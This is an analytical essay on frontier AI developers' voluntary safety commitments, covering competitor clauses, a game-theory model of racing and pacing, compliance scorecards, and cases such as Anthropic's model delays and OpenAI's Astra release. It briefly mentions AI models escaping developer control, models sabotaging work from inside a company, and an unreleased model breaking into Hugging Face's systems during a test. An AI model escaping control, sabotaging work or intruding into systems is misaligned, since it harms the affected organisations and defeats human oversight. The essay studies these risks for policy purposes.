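| Microsoft | February 2025 | Assessments consider the "marginal capability uplift" over existing tools, including open-weights models |
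| Amazon | February 2025 | Thresholds concern help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework said more plainly that whether the company adopted safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company then removed that line, but kept the option of lowering security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security.

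If Meta's wording is read literally, two equally dangerous models from different companies would both fall short of the critical threshold, because an attacker could use either one in place of the other and neither would be essential to the attack. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

### The argument for a conditional promise

Anthropic gave the fullest defense of this approach. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

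1. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, not just one.
2. If one developer pauses and the others don't, the total risk falls very little.
3. The developers with the weakest protections then set the pace.
4. The developer that paused falls behind, and loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
5. Pausing alone could therefore leave the world less safe, so a developer should promise to do it only if others are similarly careful.

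Anthropic was describing a future problem. It said that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

When one company already offers a dangerous model, a second adds little risk in some cases but not in others. Williams and colleagues start with a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. If one unguarded model is already available, a second adds little danger, but only if the terrorist knows about the first, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. Accidents are different because a model that gives bad medical advice does more harm as more people use it. A second model also adds to the risk of losing control. If each of two models independently has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent, and keeping one of them out of use cuts that to 1 percent.

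The argument from marginal risk works worst for loss of control, which is one of the main dangers from models that can automate AI research. This is awkward for Anthropic, because Appendix A requires a delay only for those models.

Premises 3 and 4 depend on how close the rivals are and how long the pause lasts. A developer would probably still have a leading laboratory after a one-month pause, but might not after three years. Anthropic had a long pause in mind. Its old policy was widely understood to require, at the higher thresholds, security that could keep out a hostile state. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite he led, Karnofsky (2026) saw no plausible way to achieve this within two years without pausing development, "potentially for years", or slowing it about as much. In its own announcement, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization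 RAND calls the highest level of such security "currently not possible" and expects it to require government help.

There is a good argument against a developer promising to stop alone for as long as it takes. That argument doesn't rule out promising to stop alone for a fixed period that the developer can sustain, and it doesn't show that the developer should decide whether its rivals are careful enough.

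### Was the reason new?

The previous revisions raised the question of whether people who relied on a promise would have accepted the reason for changing it. Competition is a poor reason by this test because people had foreseen it. In its 2023 introduction to policies of this kind, which Karnofsky quotes at length, METR asked what would happen if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and suggested an escape clause for that situation. Karnofsky also suggested one in his 2024 primer for Carnegie.

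Karnofsky doesn't really dispute this. He writes that the poor prospects for regulation are "not a very recent update", and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He says the rewrite was mainly about correcting design flaws. One was the assumption that a model's danger would become clear early enough for a company to warn the world. Anthropic turned on stronger biological safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

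That is new information and a good reason to doubt that a pause at the threshold would persuade anybody. But Anthropic's main stated reason for the change was the collective-action problem, which it could have explained just as well in 2023.

The dispute is partly about what people thought Anthropic had promised. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

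Williams and Freund agree that the company failed to correct that impression. When people mistake a developer's conditional promise for an unconditional one, they trust the developer more than it has earned, and they discover the mistake only when the condition matters.

### Who checks the condition?

Before a developer relaxes its safeguards, OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one both require it to establish that a rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them won't add much risk. Williams and colleagues think developers could get any of these wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed the relevant threshold, and it would know much less about a rival's. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret. A developer could therefore easily overestimate how dangerous a rival's model is and underestimate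 the rival's precautions. It could also easily fail to look hard for these errors, because both save it money.

Karnofsky acknowledges this weakness in Appendix A. He says the clause signals intentions and doesn't try to solve the coordination problem robustly, and that both its benefits and its drawbacks are "pretty low". He opposed anything stronger because Anthropic knows so little about its competitors. A promise to pause unless it had evidence of their good behavior might force it into a very expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea. Still, if Anthropic found a convincing way to prevent catastrophe from a misaligned model, he expects it would say so publicly or share the evidence privately, and if every company did the same, these promises could help prevent a race to the bottom.

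This is a reasonable defense of having the clause, but it confirms the objection. Anthropic wrote the condition, will judge whether it has been met, and expects that it often won't be able to tell.

Some critics thought the details hardly mattered because Anthropic can rewrite the whole policy at any time. Karnofsky replied that he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed a year of hard work to get it. His account is evidence that the policy is hard to change from inside the company, although Anthropic has revised it four times since.

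### Can every developer blame the next?

A competitor clause lets the least careful developer affect everyone else's standards. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could go wrong. Standards might fall suddenly if one developer abandons its safeguards and the others drop theirs to keep up. Or they might slip gradually. Suppose each developer regards a 5 percent increase in total risk as too small to matter. Ten such increases in a row would raise total risk by 63 percent.

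OpenAI's clause requires it to remain more protective than the rival it cites, so two developers with this clause couldn't take turns undercutting each other. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a third developer that had no such rule. Anthropic's old clause didn't set a minimum of this kind.

Appendix A could leave every developer with weak safeguards. Two developers that adopt it must keep strong safeguards if both have them, but neither has to improve if both have weak ones, because neither can find strong evidence that the other is careful. Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard that it could adopt at the same cost is one possible remedy, and Williams and Freund hope other companies will copy it. But the promise only requires Anthropic to try, and it doesn't cover safeguards that cost more.

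Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but came to view it more favorably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and later used the escape clause, which would have encouraged it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks, which is what it did. They prefer the third option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

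They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They argue that if collective action really is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Karnofsky says regulators could correctly conclude from the rewrite that they can't leave safety to the companies.

The two sides disagree most about what would happen if one developer paused alone. Williams and Freund think the pause would be a credible signal that the danger was serious, and could prompt governments to act. Karnofsky expects that in the current political climate it would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leader in a race is usually the most credible one to offer a draw. He doubts that any frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like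 this. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a partial exception from August, but two weeks is too short to prove him wrong.

### When would two rivals slow down?

Karnofsky also denies that the AI race is currently a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both be better off if both held back, but each gains by going ahead. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause simply as an opportunity. Whether a conditional promise can work depends on whether he is right.

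Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety line represents how much capability the world can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the line. If either goes above it, a disaster can strike, at hazard rate λ, and permanently end both firms' profits.

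A firm with capability A facing a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much its own progress helps it and β measures how much its rival's progress hurts it. In the model, α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Take r = 0.15 a year, g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.10, and suppose both firms start exactly on the safety line. If they pace, meaning that they advance along the line at speed 0.5, their profits grow by 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 a year without any risk. This is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times their current annual profit. If they race, profits grow by 0.10 a year but disaster may strike. With a constant hazard, racing is worth

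1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

That is less than 10 only if λ is above 0.05, which is roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster each year. Above this level, both firms would be better off pacing, but they may race anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. With a constant hazard, the two boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.05 here, and (1 − g)α. The second depends on α itself, not just on the difference between α and β. If α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, it is 0.15.

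| Hazard (λ) | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing is an equilibrium, and pacing forever from the safety line isn't |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing forever isn't |

In the middle range, two firms with identical finances could end up in either equilibrium, depending on what each expects of the other. That range is (1 − g)β wide, so it grows with the harm a rival's progress does. Faster safety progress lowers both boundaries. At g = 0.8, they would be 0.02 and 0.06.

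To see what a conditional promise adds, suppose the hazard is 0.10 and each firm must choose one speed forever. The table shows what a firm earns.

| | Rival paces forever | Rival races forever |
|---|---|---|
| Firm paces forever | 10 | 3.3 |
| Firm races forever | 20 | 6.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns more by racing, whatever its rival does, yet both would earn more if both paced (10 each) than if both raced (6.7 each). If one firm made an unbreakable promise to pace, its rival would race and earn 20, and the firm that promised would earn 3.3.

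In the actual model, firms can respond to each other. The pacing equilibrium works because a firm that falls behind races until it catches up. A firm that breaks away therefore faces a racing rival almost immediately, and its payoff from staying ahead is 6.7, less than the 10 it gave up. Between 0.05 and 0.15, a firm can keep its rival pacing by promising to pace only while the rival does, but not by promising to pace regardless. Below 0.05, neither promise works. Above 0.15, both do, because racing no longer gives a higher payoff than pacing, even against a rival that never responds.

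This supports Anthropic's claim that promising to stop alone can be a mistake, but it doesn't support Appendix A as written. Firms sustain the pacing equilibrium by starting out restrained and speeding up only after seeing a rival pull ahead. OpenAI's clause is closer to this strategy than Anthropic's second promise, which takes effect only after rivals have shown restraint. If two firms each waited for the other to show restraint first, both would race and neither would see the evidence it was waiting for.

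Pacing is also harder to start late. If both firms are already above the safety line, they can pause until the line catches up, but their existing models could still cause a disaster in the meantime. At a hazard of 0.10, a pause is worth 4 + 6e^(−D/2) to each firm, where D is how far above the line they are. Racing is worth 6.7 at any distance. Pausing becomes worse than racing when D passes about 1.6, which means a wait of more than three years. A promise to pause once models become dangerous may therefore fail if both firms have let the gap grow too large, even if each would have been willing to pace from the start.

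Karnofsky's doubt about rivals can be put in the same terms. A company that believes the hazard is 0.03 values joint racing at 1/0.08 = 12.5, more than the 10 it could get by pacing. No conditional promise from Anthropic would persuade it to pace, but convincing evidence of danger might. In the model, everyone knows the hazard and can see the safety line, but real developers disagree about both.

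The model can't be used to test Anthropic's fourth premise either, because its safety line advances at the same speed no matter who is ahead. If a careful developer speeds up safety research by staying at the frontier, the model omits a benefit of racing. It also omits a reason to slow down, because its firms care only about their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms counted some of the harm to everyone else.

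### Why secrecy makes pacing harder

The results so far assume that each firm sees its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally and reveal them only on deployment, after a fixed delay of L years. A firm can then race in secret for L years before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L that the rival can't close. In the equilibrium they construct for the middle range of hazards, both firms pace until one discovers that the other has raced, and then both race forever.

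The longest delay at which pacing survives depends on the hazard. With the same figures as before, it works out as follows.

| Hazard (λ) | Longest delay that still permits pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.055 | 6 months |
| 0.06 | 1 year |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
| 0.15 or more | Any |

Secrecy undermines pacing most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. A firm then has little to lose from a race, so even a short head start can tempt it to break its promise. When the danger is greater, a firm would lose so much in the eventual race that it keeps pacing even if rivals would take a long time to notice a breach.

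These figures probably understate the danger of secrecy, because in this version an AI model carries no risk until its developer deploys it. But Anthropic worries about models that could sabotage its work from inside the company. With such models, a firm that raced in secret could endanger everyone before its rival had anything to respond to.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic did this in part, but Anthropic's redactions limited what rivals could learn. Information that would reassure a rival about Anthropic's pace could also help that rival go faster, which may be the hardest practical obstacle to a conditional promise.

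### Penalties for broken pledges

An earlier model, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira, 2022), adds a penalty for breaking a pledge. Developers in a race can choose whether to pledge to act safely, and those who pledge and then cheat are punished. Punishing all risky behavior could hold back innovation that society would have wanted. Punishing only those who break a pledge avoids much of this problem, because developers remain free not to make one.

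That result depends on the pledge being binding and on someone being able to recognize a breach. A competitor clause makes a breach harder to recognize. A developer can relax its safeguards, point to a careless rival, and say it has kept its promise. Anyone who wanted to punish it would first have to show that it was wrong about the rival.

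## What developers did when their promises fell due

Someone has to discover that a developer broke a pledge before anyone can punish it. Researchers have systematically reviewed companies' records at least three times. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that companies had done what they promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the promises themselves. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded how safely companies behaved, regardless of what they had promised.

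| Subject of the scores | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Content of safety frameworks | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Safety practices in general | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

OpenAI received scores of 83 percent, 33 percent and a C. These scores are compatible, because a company can publish a lot about its tests while promising little about how it will act on the results.

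### Evidence of compliance

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on the pledge's wording. On weight security, for example, they asked whether a company had security practices for its weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. They gave a company a point only if they found proof in something the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and each scored at least 60 percent.

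Companies did worst on weight security, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero can mean that a company neglected to secure its weights or that it secured them without disclosing how. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with good security has reason to withhold details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues add that the weight security commitment was a poor fit for signatories that mostly don't develop models. The low average is therefore good evidence that the public can't tell whether the weights are safe from theft, but only weak evidence that they aren't.

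High scores are also easy to misread. OpenAI published evidence that it did most of what it had promised, but it might have done the same things without promising. None of the 30 questions covers whether a company held back a dangerous model, because the White House commitments didn't require companies to do so.

### Grades for the promises themselves

Stelling and colleagues scored developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving firm promises more credit than phrases like "we may consider". The median framework scored 18 percent. A developer that copied the best treatment of each criterion from its rivals would score 54 percent. The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there is 20 percent, and copying would raise a developer's score to 75 percent.

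A young industry was likely to score poorly against aviation, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low scores. The scores also depend only on what developers wrote down, so they would be too low for a developer with strong unpublished practices and too high for one that ignored its own framework. Developers get credit for setting a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI, which ran the study, disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

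Stelling and colleagues do mention some failures to follow through. Six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework and hadn't done so. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer usually reports test results, although xAI's framework promised to share them. xAI had also put specific thresholds in a draft of its framework, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version came out in August without them. Removing thresholds from a draft broke no promise, but the timing looks bad.

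### Grades for behavior

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven reviewers evidence on 37 indicators, collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey about practices that outsiders can't easily see, such as whistleblower protections. Their answers make private compliance easier to assess, though the reviewers still largely had to take the companies' word for it.

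The reviewers graded companies against an absolute standard, so a company that never promised anything could get the same F as one that broke every promise. The grades are therefore weak evidence of how credible a company's commitments are.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause alone, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anyone can check this by comparing old documents with new ones. The developers changed these promises rather than breaking them. Rewriting a promise before it falls due doesn't count as a breach, so even a perfect record of compliance could be misleading.

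To learn what developers do when keeping a promise is expensive, one has to look at individual cases.

### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, shortly before Anthropic was due to launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which retells a Bloomberg report in Spanish, reports that Amodei delayed the launch, even though rivals were rushing to launch their own models and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

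Three months later, Anthropic couldn't reach the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that someone might use the model to try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", as Obsolete reported. Anthropic therefore launched the model under the stricter ASL-3 standard, with filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security for the weights.

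An earlier promise required this, and Anthropic kept it without giving up the launch because it had started strengthening its safeguards before it needed them, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. In the pause example, keeping the promise meant a loss of 6, which a developer can honestly reduce by preparing early. A developer can also reduce it, less admirably, by changing the terms, as Anthropic had done when it narrowed the security standard eight days before the launch.

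Outsiders could check about half of what Anthropic did. Anyone with an account can try to get past the filters on a released model, but outsiders can't easily see how well a company guards its weights. Wang and colleagues had run into the same difficulty.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it was so good at hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working attacks without human guidance, which could cost as little as $50 per run.

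No earlier promise seems to have required Anthropic to restrict access to the model. The company's policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research and sabotage, but not for hacking. Anthropic could probably have sold the model to everyone without breaching that policy.

Anthropic withheld its strongest model from general sale for about two months. In June it released a version with more safeguards, Claude Fable 5. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

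This restraint was fairly easy to observe. Customers knew they couldn't buy the model, and a software company that received a report of a flaw could confirm it. Anthropic's reasons were harder to check. A company short of computing power might also limit an expensive model to a few customers, and exclusivity can be good marketing. These possibilities don't show that Anthropic was insincere, but they make it hard to tell how much it gave up by restricting the model.

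### What OpenAI had promised about Critical models

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best test of an explicit promise to stop, because its framework had one for exactly this situation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The framework sets out three requirements for such a model:

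1. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.
2. The safeguards must sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model.
3. They must also sufficiently minimize that risk before release.

An internal group, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

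OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a more definite test for release than "sufficiently minimize", which has no rating scale. The framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place. OpenAI set this threshold itself too, and did its own scoring, but it would have had to publish a rating that people could dispute.

### What OpenAI did about Astra

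| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in some training, and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

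On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it was pausing Astra activities that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. Other work on Astra could continue under closer monitoring.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the promise. In OpenAI's favor, it had not yet rated the model as Critical, though it could not rule that rating out. The framework also lets development resume once OpenAI has *specified* a Critical standard, and the company listed stricter controls in the same announcement. But the framework requires additional safeguards during development even for models that are only forecast to reach the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI had defined stronger security requirements but had only started putting them in place. A strict reader could argue that all development of Astra should have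 stopped until those requirements were met.

OpenAI arguably complied with its promise, but the promise required less than it first appeared to, so it is hard to call the outcome a clear breach or a clear success.

The promise to halt was easier to satisfy because the April 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards required at the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but a model reached it first. When Astra arrived, outsiders had no earlier standard to compare with the safeguards OpenAI chose.

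The two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, is also weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI attributes the pause mainly to a different event, in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI might have paused after such an embarrassing incident even without a published framework.

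Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the restraint caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

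OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, and it may have used that time well. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring had to handle the other 8.5 percent. But OpenAI hadn't said beforehand what refusal rate would be enough, so even if an outsider repeated the test and got 80 percent, that wouldn't prove a breach.

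OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior. But examining the model wouldn't tell the evaluators when OpenAI would otherwise have released it.

OpenAI next halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A halted rollout is easier for the public to notice than a delayed training run, because people rarely know when a training run was planned.

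### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from a planned date in November 2026 to January 2027. No earlier promise clearly required the delay. A few weeks before, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research was met, but its current policy requires a delay in that case only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are careful.

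Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it would be giving up almost half its lead. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 110 days, as METR estimates, it grows by about 30 percent in six weeks.

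Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't fit well with Hermle and Leicht's prediction that funders would punish a developer for holding back, though one day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks.

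Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. At the same pace of progress, task length grows about 9 percent in two weeks. The real effect is probably smaller, because the company can presumably keep using its older models for research during the wait. Unlike the delay, the wait is a promise about future models, although Anthropic describes it as experimental.

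### How much an unseen delay proves

A skeptic could reply that the delay proves very little because the public never saw Anthropic's original training schedule. Late chips, an unfinished data center or a problem with the training data could have moved the date to January, and the company could then have presented the delay as caution. There is no evidence that this happened, but a reader of the announcement couldn't rule it out.

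The more easily a reckless developer could have made the same announcement, the less it should change anyone's mind. Suppose an observer thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and is sure that a careful company would announce such a delay. If a reckless company would announce one 80 percent of the time, because nobody could catch it lying, the announcement raises the chance that Anthropic is careful from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56 percent. If outsiders could verify the delay, a reckless company would have to carry it out. If it would then announce one only 10 percent of the time, the same announcement would raise the chance that Anthropic is careful to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent.

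Anthropic's announcement probably falls somewhere between these cases. Many employees must know the original schedule, and a listed company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They might be able to confirm both the delay and the 14-day waits. That would help the public only if Anthropic let them publish what they found, which it doesn't always do, as it redacted parts of METR's assessment.

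### Restraint that a developer chose and restraint that it promised

The pause example shows why we can learn less about promises from these cases than one might hope. Pausing reduces the developer's payoff by 6, and breaking a promise to pause reduces it by 2. If the developer values preventing harm through a pause at more than 6, it will pause even without a promise. If it values this at less than 4, it will break its promise. The promise changes its decision only between 4 and 6, where it would otherwise continue but pauses to avoid the loss from breaking its promise.

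Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and its November delay seem to belong above 6. The company thought restraint was worth its drawbacks, and it deserves credit for that. But these choices don't show what it would do if it wanted to go ahead and a promise were its only reason not to. The Claude Opus 4 and Astra cases did involve promises, but Anthropic had its safeguards ready and OpenAI could satisfy its framework without stopping all work, so both companies might have done much the same without a promise. None of these cases clearly shows a developer keeping a promise that it would have preferred to break.

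Such cases may be missing partly because developers have rewritten their most demanding promises. Four of them weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally, which left fewer situations where a developer would have to either pause against its wishes or openly break its promise.

Developers have also shown more restraint than they were willing to promise. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing down, but only if many companies in several countries stopped together. No company would commit to slowing down first. Within six months, both had slowed some of their training without any such agreement.

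That was good for safety, but it came too late to help anyone who had to plan in June. Rivals deciding whether to hold back their own models and legislators deciding whether to write a law couldn't count on delays that nobody had promised. They can't count on Anthropic's current delay either. Amodei says the company will extend it if safety progress isn't satisfactory by January, but Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory.

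## How a developer can bind itself

For others to rely on a delay, the developer has to give up some of its freedom to end it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why giving up choices can help. In one of his examples, a buyer haggling over a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Even if the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, buying it for $18,000 would now cost $23,000 in all. The seller can see that the buyer will refuse to pay more than $16,000, so a seller who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house has to accept that price.

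The seller could offer the third party money to cancel the bet. The third party gains nothing while the buyer keeps to the limit, so a small sum might be enough. The bet therefore protects the buyer only if the third party is harder to reach or to tempt than the buyer.

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) studies companies that back their promises with hostages, meaning assets they forfeit if they break a deal. The best hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it and little to the party that holds it, because otherwise the holder may look for an excuse to keep it.

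These ideas suggest four questions to ask about any commitment device:

1. Who can release the developer from its promise?
2. What does the developer lose by breaking it?
3. Who would notice?
4. Would the device still hold if the gain from a breach were ten times larger?

A tenfold rise is plausible. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 13 times its level a year earlier.

### The people who can change the rules

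Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy, called the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose any changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the Trust doesn't have to agree. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so staff and customers may first learn of a weaker rule when it is already in force. They may also learn little from the changelog, where the entry for the February 2026 rewrite, the largest change so far, consists of two sentences and a link.

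The chief executive and the officer also decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead, and the officer interprets the policy. They can therefore escape an inconvenient rule by rewriting it with the board's approval, or without that approval by reading the rule generously or finding that the model satisfies it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires even less for a change. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the decision but doesn't have to approve it first. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework left approval of its response to a dangerous model to bodies "such as" three councils, all inside Google. Anthropic has the most demanding procedure of the three companies, but none of them gives an outsider a veto.

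### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

The Trust is meant to have five independent trustees, and its single special share lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It also can't overturn a change to the safety policy. If the trustees objected to one, they would have to replace enough directors to win a vote, and the new rule might take effect before they found candidates. Zvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

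The OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 suggests that people with formal power over a company can be overruled when a lot of money is at stake. The directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, yet investors and staff got their decision reversed after five days, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. OpenAI was then worth a little over $80 billion. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic expected to be worth $1.5 trillion when it listed, so its trustees could face a dispute over almost 19 times as much money. Anthropic's investors have less power than OpenAI's had, but its staff own shares too.

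The Trust's narrower powers may be more useful. Since April 2026 it has been able to require an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. Trustees who suspect that the company is playing down a danger can now ask for evidence without first firing anyone, although the review may be private.

### Reports, reviewers and staff

Unless the Trust requests it, Anthropic has to submit a Risk Report to outside reviewers only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that a reader couldn't judge whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the public version omits this much.

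It isn't clear whether the first condition now holds. Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It could argue that no current model has crossed the threshold and that it doesn't yet owe a review. The next report is due by February 2027. The Trust could settle the matter by asking for a review itself.

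Anthropic has written good rules for choosing reviewers. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with its staff. Reviewers may criticize the company's conduct as long as they don't reveal confidential information. But Anthropic sends reviewers the report up to a week after sending it to the board and the Trust, then gives them 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer have already decided whether to proceed, so the review can embarrass them over a bad decision but can't prevent it.

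Anthropic also commits to keep its practices consistent with each Risk Report or to report noteworthy departures, so it can release itself from a described practice by disclosing the change. It says it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk, but this is only a goal.

Employees would be the first to notice a breach. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* lists an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the policy, an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, and a forum for general concerns. Reports don't all have to go through the officer, and employees must be able to take complaints about the officer to a board member. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them, and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that poses a serious safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only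 "may" tell the public.

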